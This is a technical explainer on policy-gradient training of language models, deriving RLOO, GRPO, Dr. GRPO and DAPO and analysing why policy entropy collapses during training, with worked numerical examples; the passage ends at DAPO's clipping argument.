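# How REINFORCE-style training of language models fails: entropy collapse and length inflation in RLOO, GRPO and their successors

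## Leave-one-out policy gradients and what GRPO adds to them

Reinforcement learning trains a system on scores for its own attempts instead of on examples to copy. Developers of large language models use it late in training, after the model has learned to predict text and usually to follow instructions, to make its answers more helpful or to help it solve more mathematics and programming problems correctly. Much of this work descends from REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992. In the versions now common, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, a scoring procedure grades them, and training then makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) is the simplest of these methods. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is the best known, largely because the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning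 model DeepSeek-R1.

REINFORCE-style training of language models fails in several recognisable ways. The model can become nearly deterministic early in training, so that its answers to a prompt are almost identical (entropy collapse). Its answers can grow longer without a matching gain in quality (length inflation). All the answers to a prompt can earn the same score, so that the prompt provides no learning signal. Training can also break down abruptly after going well. Some of these failures arise in the core that all the methods share and others in the parts that GRPO adds, and we need the formulas for both to tell which is which.

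### Sampling, entropy and rewards

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given a prompt $q$ and the tokens written so far, $o_{<t}$, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampler draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it, and the cycle repeats until the model produces an end marker or hits a length limit. Reinforcement learning calls the model a policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The probability of a whole answer $o$ is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

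$$\log \pi_\theta(o \mid q) = \sum_{t=1}^{|o|} \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$$

Because the sampler draws at random, one prompt yields different answers on different tries. How different they are depends on how widely the model spreads its probability at each position, and entropy measures that spread. At position $t$, with $v$ running over the vocabulary,

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid q, o_{<t}) \, \log \pi_\theta(v \mid q, o_{<t})$$

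Policy entropy is the average of $H_t$ over all $N$ token positions in a batch of sampled answers, $H(\pi_\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum H_t$. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. If a model assigns 50% probability to each of two tokens, the entropy at that position is 0.69 nats. With 99% on one token and 1% on the other it is 0.06, and with all the probability on one token it is zero. Averaging $-\log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$ over the sampled tokens gives an estimate that takes little compute and has the same expected value, provided the tokens were sampled from the policy itself.

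Each answer then needs a score, its reward $R$. This can come from a reward model, a second network trained on people's comparisons of pairs of answers to give the preferred answer in each pair the higher score. For tasks with checkable results, it can come instead from a verifier, a rule or program that tests whether the answer is right. In the mathematics runs of *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a verifier that gives a reward of 1 if the response contains the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A reward model can grade almost anything, but it only approximates human judgement and can be wrong, especially on answers unlike those in its training data.

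### The REINFORCE gradient and its baseline

Training should raise the expected reward $J(\theta)$, the average reward over prompts and over answers that the policy samples. For a single prompt, the gradient of this quantity (the direction in which to move the parameters so that it rises fastest) is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_{o} R(q,o) \, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(o \mid q)$$

Nobody can compute this sum, since it runs over every possible answer. It is also not yet an average over samples, so sampling cannot estimate it. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, set out the standard remedy, known as the log-derivative trick. The identity $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ turns the sum into an expectation:

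$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ R(q,o) \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q) \right]$$

This is the REINFORCE gradient. To estimate it, one samples some answers, computes for each the direction that would make it more likely, multiplies that direction by the answer's reward, and averages the results.

The estimate is correct on average but can be very noisy. For example, suppose a policy with one parameter chooses between two answers, each with probability one half, and the first earns a reward of 11 and the second 10. Under the usual logistic parametrisation, the two log-probability gradients are 0.5 and −0.5, so a single sample gives an estimate of either 5.5 or −5. Their average, 0.25, is the true gradient, but estimating it accurately takes many samples because the individual estimates vary so much. Subtracting 10.5 from both rewards removes the noise, because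 either sample then gives exactly 0.25.

The number subtracted is the baseline $b$, and what remains of the reward after the subtraction is the advantage, whose sign determines whether the update makes the answer more or less likely. Subtracting a baseline leaves the expected gradient alone because the extra term averages to zero. Probabilities sum to one whatever the parameters are, and so

$$\mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ b \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q) \right] = b \sum_o \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(o \mid q) = b \, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

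The first step pulls $b$ out of the expectation, which is valid only if $b$ does not depend on the answer whose gradient it multiplies. $b$ may depend on the prompt, past rewards or other answers.

The oldest simple baseline is a running average of all rewards so far. It ignores the difference between easy and hard prompts, so a mediocre answer to an easy prompt can be reinforced more strongly than a good answer to a hard one. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), for years the usual algorithm for language models, trains a separate network, the value model, to predict the reward still to come from each token position. This prediction adapts to the prompt, but the value model is typically about as large as the policy and must be trained alongside it.

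### Leaving one answer out

RLOO gets a baseline for each prompt without a value model. The policy samples $G$ answers to the prompt independently, and each answer's baseline is the mean reward of the other $G-1$:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

The update averages $A_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)$ over the group. Since $R_i$ does not appear in its own baseline, the proof above applies exactly. Every token of an answer gets the same advantage, regardless of how much it contributed to the result.

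Researchers usually cite *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2019) for the idea. Kool and colleagues worked on the travelling salesman problem, where a model outputs a tour city by city and shorter tours score better. They reported that drawing several samples per problem reached the same performance with less data. The estimator is somewhat older, and *Double Control Variates for Gradient Estimation* (2021) also credits it to Salimans and Knowles (2014).

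Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) brought RLOO to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training of language models against a reward model of human preferences, in *Back to Basics*. They argued that PPO's safeguard against large updates is rarely needed in this setting, because a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step. In their PPO runs, the safeguard cut off less than 5% of the loss on average, and switching it off slightly helped, if anything. They compared RLOO with PPO and with DPO (Direct Preference Optimization, which trains directly on preference pairs without sampling answers), using models of about 7 billion parameters and GPT-4 as the judge. On a summarisation dataset, RLOO with four samples per prompt beat the reference summaries 77.9% of the time, against 67.6% for PPO and 66.6% for DPO. On Anthropic's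 Helpful and Harmless dialogues, a model built on Llama-7B scored 64.1% with RLOO, 32.0% with PPO and 61.9% with DPO.

These numbers matter more to the history of the method than to any current ranking, and they are only weak evidence about how RLOO fails. Ahmadian and colleagues measured answer length and diversity for the Llama models on the dialogue data. RLOO's answers averaged 60.6 tokens, PPO's 16.5 and DPO's 104.4. The widest lead over PPO in the paper, 32 points, comes from these runs, and some of it may reflect the fact that PPO's answers were about a quarter as long as RLOO's. The diversity score measures how varied the word sequences in the answers are. For two-word sequences, it was 0.43 for RLOO, 0.60 for PPO and 0.39 for DPO. Across the eight training set-ups in the comparison, the score never rises as answers get longer, so RLOO's lower score than PPO's may also reflect length.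 This makes the score a poor stand-in for policy entropy, which the paper does not report. Ahmadian and colleagues also say they did not study reward over-optimisation, in which the score from the reward model keeps rising while true quality does not.

### The four additions in GRPO

GRPO comes from the other direction. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the DeepSeek paper that introduced it, starts from PPO, drops the value model and uses the mean reward of the group as the baseline. The objective to maximise is the group's average of one term $J_i$ for each answer:

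$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[ \frac{J_1 + \dots + J_G}{G} \right], \qquad J_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|} \sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|} \Big\{ \min\big( \rho_{i,t} A_i, \ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon) \, A_i \big) - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}} \Big\}$$

with

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}, \qquad \rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})}$$

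Set beside RLOO, this contains four new things.

GRPO divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This puts every group on the same scale, whatever the range of its rewards. It also weights prompts unequally, because dividing by a small standard deviation enlarges the advantages in groups whose rewards barely differ. The proof that subtracting a baseline leaves the gradient unbiased does not extend to this division, because the standard deviation depends on the rewards it rescales.

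The next factor, $1/|o_i|$, averages the loss over the tokens of each answer. This gives every answer equal weight, so a token in a 1,000-token answer has a tenth of the weight of a token in a 100-token answer with the same advantage. Liu and colleagues attribute part of the growth in answer length in GRPO runs to this factor.

Generating answers takes a lot of compute, so developers like to use each batch for more than one update. After the first update, the policy differs slightly from the one that generated the answers, so any further update on them is off-policy. The importance ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ corrects for this by dividing a token's current probability by its probability when it was sampled. At the first update the two probabilities are equal, so the ratio is 1, its gradient is $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, and the term reduces to ordinary REINFORCE. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement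 Learning from Human Feedback*, gives one to four updates per batch as common practice.

Clipping limits those repeated updates by removing a token's gradient once its probability has moved far enough in the direction its advantage favors. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and a token had probability 0.10 when sampled. If its advantage is positive, the gradient disappears once the probability passes 0.12. If its advantage is negative, the gradient disappears once the probability drops below 0.08. Because of the minimum in the formula, a token that has moved the wrong way keeps its full gradient, so one with a positive advantage whose probability has slipped to 0.07 still gets pushed back up. Clipping sets no hard limit on the policy, since a single step can overshoot the boundary and updates driven by other tokens can move a clipped token further.

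The last addition is more of a relocation. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has drifted from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. In RLOO, as Ahmadian and colleagues use it, the penalty is part of the reward:

$$R_i = r_i - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_i \mid q)}$$

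where $r_i$ is the reward model's score. The penalty thus passes through the leave-one-out comparison, and what counts against an answer is drifting more than the other answers in its group. In GRPO the penalty stands in the loss as a separate term for each token and leaves the advantage untouched. *DeepSeekMath* estimates it as $x - \log x - 1$, where $x$ is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. The expression is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise.

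How much the penalty matters depends on the scorer. Ahmadian and colleagues call it crucial with a reward model, because text loses coherence without it. Liu and colleagues point out that a rule-based verifier does not become less accurate as the policy moves away from its starting point, so they drop the penalty and save the memory the reference model would use. Lambert notes in the September 2026 edition that many reasoning training setups now switch the penalty off.

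The run that introduced GRPO did not test the ratio or the clipping in its formula. DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 mathematics questions, with 64 answers per question, a KL coefficient of 0.04 and a trained reward model. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. But the policy made only one update after each round of sampling, so the ratio was always 1 and clipping had no effect.

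### From GRPO back to RLOO

GRPO's baseline includes the answer's own reward, which seems to break the rule that a baseline must not depend on the answer it serves. The damage turns out to be a constant factor. Write $\bar{R}$ for the mean of all $G$ rewards and multiply the centred reward by $G/(G-1)$:

$$\frac{G}{G-1}\left(R_i - \bar{R}\right) = \frac{G}{G-1} R_i - \frac{1}{G-1} R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

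The right-hand side is the RLOO advantage. Including an answer's own reward in the mean shrinks every advantage by the same proportion, which is half for groups of two and under 2% for groups of 64. If the group size stays fixed, a higher learning rate makes up for this. Liu and colleagues give this derivation in support of Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), their version of GRPO without the two divisions. With one update per batch and no KL penalty, Dr. GRPO and RLOO differ only by this scale factor.

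For example, a group of four answers with one correct has rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0. The correct answer's RLOO advantage is 1, because the other three rewards average 0. Each wrong answer's is −1/3, because the other three average 1/3. Subtracting the group mean of 0.25 instead gives 0.75 and −0.25, and multiplying these by $G/(G-1) = 4/3$ recovers the RLOO values. GRPO divides the centred rewards by their standard deviation, 0.433, which gives about 1.73 and −0.58. (Code that computes the standard deviation with $G-1$ in the denominator gets 1.5 and −0.5.) Within this group, these scalings change only the size of the update, since the correct answer's advantage is always three times as large in magnitude as each wrong answer's. Across prompts, GRPO's scaling also changes how much each group counts relative to the others, because the standard deviation varies from group to group while $G/(G-1)$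 does not.

Most later variants keep some of the four additions and alter or drop the others. The most widely copied, DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization), keeps the standard deviation, averages the loss over all tokens in the group, sets separate lower and upper bounds for clipping, and trains only on groups that contain both correct and incorrect answers (*DAPO*, 2025). The table lists each method as its paper defines it. The names are used more loosely in software, and Lambert notes that the RLOO advantage can be combined with PPO's clipping.

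| Method | Divides by the group's standard deviation | Divides each answer's loss by its length | Clipped importance ratios | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | no | no | no | in the reward |
| GRPO | yes | yes | yes, one $\varepsilon$ for both sides | in the loss |
| Dr. GRPO | no | no, uses a constant | yes, one $\varepsilon$ for both sides | none |
| DAPO | yes | no, uses the group's total token count | yes, separate bounds | none |

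GRPO and DAPO are now common starting points in published research. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) calls GRPO popular, *ARES* (2025) cites DAPO's widespread use, and *Learning from Hard Prompts* (August 2026) and *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (September 2026) still build on DAPO.

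## Why the policy's entropy falls

Entropy can collapse without clipping, although clipping can lower it further. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. One run made eight updates on each batch of answers, and the other made only one, so clipping never took effect. In both runs, entropy started at about 0.25 nats, dropped sharply within 50 steps and soon came close to zero. In the paper's main experiments, the single-update runs use a learning rate 2.83 times as high, which probably makes up for some of the missing updates.

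The single-update run still divided its advantages by the group's standard deviation, but each group's update points in the same direction as in RLOO. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls RLOO "strictly on-policy", as the single-update run also was. The cause should therefore lie in the core REINFORCE update that all these methods share.

### How a change in the logits changes entropy

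At each position the model computes a number $z_v$, called a logit, for every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Suppose a training step changes each logit by a small amount $dz_v$. Differentiating the softmax gives

$$dp_v = p_v \Big( dz_v - \sum_u p_u \, dz_u \Big)$$

A token therefore gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average, where the average weights each token by its probability. The entropy $H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$ changes by $-\sum_v (1 + \log p_v)\, dp_v$. The 1 drops out because the changes in probability sum to zero. Substituting for $dp_v$ leaves

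$$dH = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v \Big( dz_v - \sum_u p_u \, dz_u \Big) = -\operatorname{Cov}_{v \sim p}\big( \log p_v, \, dz_v \big)$$

The covariance is positive when the logits of likely tokens tend to rise more than those of unlikely ones. Such a step shifts probability toward tokens that were already likely, so entropy falls. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) based their explanation of entropy collapse on this identity in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*.

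It remains to find which $dz_v$ a policy-gradient step produces. Consider one position by itself, and let $A_v$ be the average advantage of the answers that continue with token $v$. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to $z_v$ is $p_v A_v$, so with learning rate $\eta$ the logit moves by $\eta \, p_v A_v$ and

$$dH \approx -\eta \operatorname{Cov}_{v \sim p}\big( \log p_v, \, p_v A_v \big)$$

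Entropy falls if the tokens the model already favours are also the ones with high advantage.

Papers often print this formula without the extra $p_v$. *ENVS* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, does so when it restates the result of Cui and colleagues. That version applies to the natural policy gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change instead of the parameters. Under it, every logit moves by $\eta A_v$, however rarely the sampler picks the token. The two versions give entropy changes of different sizes, usually but not always with the same sign.

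### A worked case with three tokens

Take a position where the model has three possible tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.80 nats.

Suppose only the 70% token earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. The expected reward is 0.7, so the advantages are 0.3, −0.7 and −0.7. Multiplying each advantage by its token's probability and by η gives logit changes of 0.21η, −0.14η and −0.07η. The covariance of these changes with the log-probabilities is 0.099η, so entropy falls by about 0.099η.

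If only the 10% token earns the reward, the advantages become −0.1, −0.1 and 0.9, and the logits change by −0.07η, −0.02η and 0.09η. Entropy rises by about 0.032η because training moves probability from the most likely token to the less likely ones. If only the 20% token earns the reward, entropy rises by about 0.066η.

So a policy-gradient step can raise entropy as well as lower it. *ENVS* goes too far in claiming that online policy gradient cannot increase entropy without an explicit entropy bonus. That would follow only if the covariance were never negative, but Cui and colleagues describe it in their abstract as mostly positive.

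The three changes must sum to zero, apart from rounding, because rewarding every token equally gives no token an advantage and so does not change the policy.

### What a single sampled token does

Training works from sampled tokens instead of these expectations. If the sampler drew token $k$ and the answer has advantage $A$, the logit of $k$ changes by $\eta A (1 - p_k)$ and the logit of every other token $v$ by $-\eta A \, p_v$. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, work out the resulting change in entropy:

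$$\Delta H \approx -\eta A \Big( S_k - \sum_v p_v S_v \Big), \qquad S_v = p_v \, (H + \log p_v)$$

The expression in large brackets is the token's entropy factor. It is positive for likely tokens and negative for unlikely ones. Its sign and the sign of the advantage together determine whether the update raises or lowers entropy. Its values in the three-token case are as follows.

| Probability of the sampled token | Change in entropy if A = 1 | Change in entropy if A = −1 | Change at A = 1 times the probability of drawing the token |
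|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.141η | +0.141η | −0.099η |
| 0.2 | +0.332η | −0.332η | +0.066η |
| 0.1 | +0.321η | −0.321η | +0.032η |

Entropy falls when training reinforces a likely token or penalises an unlikely one, and rises in the opposite cases. Drawing either unlikely token has more than twice the effect of drawing the likely one, but the sampler draws the likely one more than twice as often as the other two combined. The last column again sums to zero.

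Wang and colleagues prove that the entropy factor averages to exactly zero for any distribution, as long as the samples come from the current policy. In their training runs, the factor's batch average was about a thousandth of the average of $S$. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove the same identity in *STARE*.

The result shows that a common explanation of entropy collapse is incomplete. In that explanation, the distribution sharpens because likely tokens are sampled more often, so training reinforces them more often. But below-average answers also consist mostly of likely tokens, and penalising those tokens flattens the distribution. If the advantage were independent of which tokens an answer contained, the two effects would cancel on average, and sampling frequency alone would not cause a drift this large.

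### Why likely tokens tend to have the higher advantage

With the average out of the way, only the dependence between advantage and token remains. Wang and colleagues write the expected change in entropy as

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta H] \approx -\eta \operatorname{Cov}\Big( A, \; S_k - \sum_v p_v S_v \Big)$$

A small difference in how often the tokens lead to correct answers is enough to change the entropy. If the three tokens above lead to a correct answer equally often, say half the time, the expected change in entropy is zero. If answers that continue with the 70% token are correct 60% of the time and the others still 50%, entropy falls by 0.0099η per update. If the 70% token leads to a correct answer 50% of the time and the others 60%, entropy rises by the same amount.

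A model that has learned from a lot of good text will usually be in the first situation. Its most common next step in a calculation is right more often than an unusual one, so correct answers contain likelier tokens than wrong answers do. Cui and colleagues found high covariance early in training, which they interpret as a sign that the model is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. The covariance then declined but stayed above zero, and entropy kept falling. Wang and colleagues measured the batch version of their formula during training. Its value fluctuated between raising and lowering entropy, with the larger values on the lowering side. They suggest that the model tends to reach correct answers through "safe" high-probability responses, while exploratory ones fail more often.

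Luo and colleagues describe the net effect on entropy as a weak residual, left over after most of the upward and downward contributions cancel. Under their assumptions, this imbalance as a share of all the contributions is inversely proportional to the length of the answers. A run then loses its entropy because the small bias repeats over many tokens and updates. They also conclude that mildly reweighting a few tokens should be enough to reverse the trend.

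Much of this evidence is correlational, but Wang and colleagues also intervened in training. They sorted the tokens of above-average answers by the sign of $S$ and trained on only one kind at a time. Entropy fell when they used only the positive tokens and rose when they used only the negative ones. The pattern was reversed in below-average answers. When they removed only the updates on positive-$S$ tokens in above-average answers, entropy rose uncontrollably. These results are strong evidence that the formula identifies what changes entropy in an actual model, although its derivation treats each position as if it had its own logits. In a real network, all positions share parameters, so an update for one token also changes the distribution at others. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the formula's match with their experiments.

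Xu and colleagues also estimated each token's contribution to the change in entropy. The total was strongly negative during the first 50 steps and moved towards zero as entropy levelled off. Their formula is rougher. Giving every token an advantage of 1 should change nothing on average, but the formula predicts a rise of about 0.20η in the three-token case. Their measured entropy curves do not depend on the formula.

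### Why the fall is fast at first and hard to undo

A fall in entropy changes how much the next batch can lower it. Suppose training has moved the three probabilities to 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, with an entropy of 0.15 nats. Rewarding only the most likely token now changes entropy by −0.005η, compared with −0.099η at the start. The entropy curve flattens because little entropy remains.

Entropy also recovers more slowly. If the rarest token were the only good one, a step would now raise entropy by 0.0016η, about a twentieth of the earlier figure, because the token is sampled less often. In a group of eight answers that all pass through this position, a token with probability 0.1 appears at least once in 57% of groups, and a token with probability 0.01 in 8%. Training cannot reinforce a token that has not been sampled. Luo and colleagues call this a self-reinforcing loop, in which lower entropy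 makes unlikely tokens rarer in the next batch, so the updates that could raise entropy become rarer too. Eventually the answers in a group may be so similar that they all earn the same reward, and the prompt then provides no learning signal.

Entropy falls faster in some runs than in others. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, reports a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, much more slowly than in the runs of Xu and colleagues, though this was a single run on a different task.

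A model can also keep gaining confidence after that confidence is no longer justified. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that runs with more severe entropy collapse ended with worse calibration. If Cui and colleagues are right about the early phase, the policy's confidence is at first a fairly good guide to correctness, and training then makes it less reliable by sharpening the policy.

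### The law of Cui and colleagues

Cui and colleagues then studied how entropy relates to the score. They trained 11 base models (models without prior instruction training) on mathematics and programming problems with verifiers. The models came from four families (Qwen2.5, Mistral, LLaMA and DeepSeek-Math) and had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In each round, the researchers sampled eight answers to each of 512 prompts and left out prompts whose answers were all correct or all wrong. They used no KL penalty by default, and the loss had no term to maintain entropy.

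Entropy fell early in every run. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps accounted for 73% of the total entropy loss and 76% of the total gain in validation score. The first 800 steps accounted for 94% of the entropy loss and over 93% of the gain.

Plotting score against entropy, they found that one curve with two coefficients described each run:

$$R = -a \, e^{H} + b$$

In the formula $R = -a e^{H} + b$, $R$ is the accuracy on validation problems, $H$ is the policy entropy, and the coefficients $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the training data. The slope is $-a e^{H}$, so $a$ determines how much accuracy the model gains per unit of entropy lost at a given entropy. At zero entropy the formula gives $R = b - a$, which Cui and colleagues interpret as the highest accuracy the run can reach. In the Qwen2.5 family, both coefficients change smoothly with the logarithm of the model's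 size.

GRPO, RLOO and PRIME (which also trains a model to reward intermediate steps) all followed the same curve relating score to entropy when used to train Qwen2.5-7B. This suggests that how a method computes advantages has little effect on that relationship, though it may well affect how fast a run moves along the curve.

The fit can also predict later scores. When the researchers estimated its coefficients from the first 36 steps of the Qwen2.5 runs, its predictions for the next 200 steps were typically off by 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. Because the formula takes entropy as its input, it predicts the score at a given entropy but not when the run will reach that entropy.

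### What the fit shows about cause

Cui and colleagues conclude that the policy trades entropy for reward and stops improving once it has no entropy left. The curve is compatible with that, but also with entropy and score having no direct influence on each other. In these runs both move in one direction, quickly at first and then slowly, and any two such series will lie close to some smooth curve. This curve is also not very distinctive, because $e^H$ only rises from 1 to 1.65 between 0 and 0.5 nats, and over that range the law is close to a straight line. The 200 or more points behind a fit are not independent, since they come from successive checkpoints. Forecasting later scores is a harder test than fitting them afterwards, but the forecasts would be just as accurate if a common cause drove both quantities and kept acting in the same way.

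Causation could also run from score to entropy. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, split the entropy of whole answers to a prompt by whether the answer is correct. If $\rho$ is the share of correct answers,

$$H = h(\rho) + \rho \, H^{+} + (1 - \rho) \, H^{-}$$

where $H^{+}$ is the entropy among correct answers, $H^{-}$ the entropy among wrong ones, and $h(\rho)$ the uncertainty about whether an answer is correct, which is never more than 0.69 nats. In their experiments wrong answers were usually several times as varied as correct ones by this measure. Accuracy alone can then push entropy down. For instance, let $H^{+}$ be 20 nats and $H^{-}$ 60 nats. If accuracy rises from 30% to 70% and nothing else changes, total entropy drops from 48.6 to 32.6 nats, although the correct answers are exactly as varied as before.

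Huang and colleagues offer this as a partial explanation of the near-linear relation that Cui and colleagues found. The match is loose because the formula describes the entropy of whole answers, while Cui and colleagues used the average entropy per token. Huang and colleagues also point out that a shift from wrong to right answers cannot explain why trained models in other studies solved fewer problems when given many attempts (a lower pass@k). For that to happen, the correct answers themselves must have become less varied.

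There are two more reasons to doubt that the ceiling is a fixed property of the model. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) argues from its own theory that entropy change is not directly tied to performance, and that an algorithm can hold entropy steady while rewards rise if it selects which advantages contribute to the gradient. Cui and colleagues also say that their law may not be universal, because other groups saw different entropy patterns with different starting models or with off-policy data. They attribute the ceiling to how entropy behaves rather than to an intrinsic limit of reinforcement learning, and therefore proposed Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, which restrain the updates on high-covariance tokens.

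The law establishes that in a run of this kind without intervention, entropy runs out and improvement stops at about the same time, and that early measurements of both give a fair idea of the final score. Determining whether the model would have kept improving with more entropy requires an experiment that changes the entropy.

### Noise that accumulates over a long run

Huang and colleagues describe another cause of falling entropy, one that doesn't depend on a link between advantage and probability. They start with iterative self-distillation, in which the model repeatedly samples answers and trains on all of them as if they were correct. This is equivalent to REINFORCE with no baseline and a reward of 1 for every answer. Because all answers get the same reward, the average update is zero, but individual updates are not, since each batch is a random sample of answers.

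This noise can lower entropy because of the shape of the entropy curve. Two tokens with equal probability have an entropy of 0.69 nats. If one of the logits rises or falls by 1, with equal chances, its average change is zero, but entropy falls to 0.58 in either case. Huang and colleagues prove more generally that if entropy is concave (curved downwards, like an arch) along every possible update, its expected value cannot rise, and it falls whenever the update has any variance. After the step, the policy samples from its new distribution, so nothing pulls it back to the old one.

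The concavity condition limits where the theorem applies. With two tokens, entropy is concave in the logits only while the more likely token has a probability below about 82%. At 95%, entropy is 0.20. Raising or lowering the difference between the logits by 1 changes it to 0.09 or 0.38, and the average of those two values is higher than 0.20. So the theorem does not guarantee that entropy falls at every step for a policy that is already confident at most positions, even if entropy still declines over the whole run.

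Experiments training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, support the theory. Entropy fell over time under self-distillation. It also fell in the reverse case, where every answer received a reward of −1. This reward mostly penalises likely answers, so most updates raised entropy, but occasional large drops outweighed the increases, as the theory predicts. Correlation between advantage and probability cannot explain either result, because every answer in each run had the same reward.

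The evidence for extending this account to ordinary reinforcement learning comes from comparing runs with and without a baseline. A baseline changes only the noise in the gradient, so the covariance account alone predicts the same initial fall in entropy either way. But entropy fell more slowly in the runs with a baseline, including those on the much smaller SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, which is evidence that noise contributes to the fall. However, the runs used a single random seed, and the small model was trained with AdamW, which rescales each update by the size of recent gradients and so makes the comparison harder to interpret.

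### Where the accounts agree and differ

Huang and colleagues present their result as an addition to the earlier ones, and the results are mathematically compatible. In both accounts, a single update can raise or lower entropy, and a constant reward has no effect on it on average to first order, meaning when only terms proportional to the learning rate are kept.

The two analyses differ in whether they keep the terms in η². The covariance effect is proportional to η, while the noise effect is proportional to η². Wang and colleagues drop the squared terms as negligible because typical learning rates are around one in a million, but Huang and colleagues rely on those terms. The argument for dropping them considers only the logits of one position. The noise effect depends on the variance summed over all the parameters that the positions share. This sum can be very large, so the noise effect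 may not be negligible even when η is small. Huang and colleagues call noise one of the main causes of entropy collapse in reinforcement learning. Their experiments show that it can lower entropy, but they do not measure how much of the fall in a normal run comes from noise and how much from covariance.

The accounts also differ in what they imply about correct answers. Huang and colleagues show that an ideal update, one that raises expected reward while staying close to the current policy, multiplies the probabilities of all equally rewarded answers by the same factor, so correct answers would keep their relative proportions. They attribute the loss of variety among correct answers partly to noise. But the plain gradient favours the likelier of two correct options even without noise. If the 70% and 10% tokens in the example are both correct, the plain gradient raises their logits by 0.14η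 and 0.02η, which increases the ratio between their probabilities. The natural gradient raises both logits by 0.20η, so the ratio stays at seven to one.

Experiments could separate the two causes, because they respond differently to the training settings. According to Huang and colleagues' formula, sampling twice as many independent answers per update halves the noise effect but doesn't change the covariance effect. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of updates should also halve the total noise effect and leave the total covariance effect roughly unchanged. If entropy fell just as far in such a run, the covariance between advantage and probability would be the main cause. Xu and colleagues observed a fast drop within the first 50 steps, when the score is usually climbing. That fits the covariance explanation better, though noise has more time to affect entropy in the long stretch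 of training that follows.

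## How clipping and reused samples change entropy

Besides the core update, clipping can also lower entropy when developers use one batch of answers for several updates. If the software that generates the answers and the software that trains on them compute the same probabilities, every importance ratio is 1 at the first update, so clipping has no effect. Under that condition, plain RLOO with one update per batch avoids this second cause of falling entropy.

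Developers can get several updates from a batch by splitting it into mini-batches, going through it more than once, or both. With a single pass, each answer is used only once, but every mini-batch after the first comes from a slightly outdated policy. The number of updates is the number of mini-batches multiplied by the number of passes.

The extra updates add little training time. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, timed 1,000 training steps of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Training took 118 hours with four updates per batch and 116 hours with one, of which 90 were spent generating answers.

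### DAPO's argument for a higher upper bound

DAPO reports that entropy dropped quickly in initial runs with PPO and GRPO, and that the sampled answers to some prompts were nearly identical. It attributes this to the upper clipping bound.

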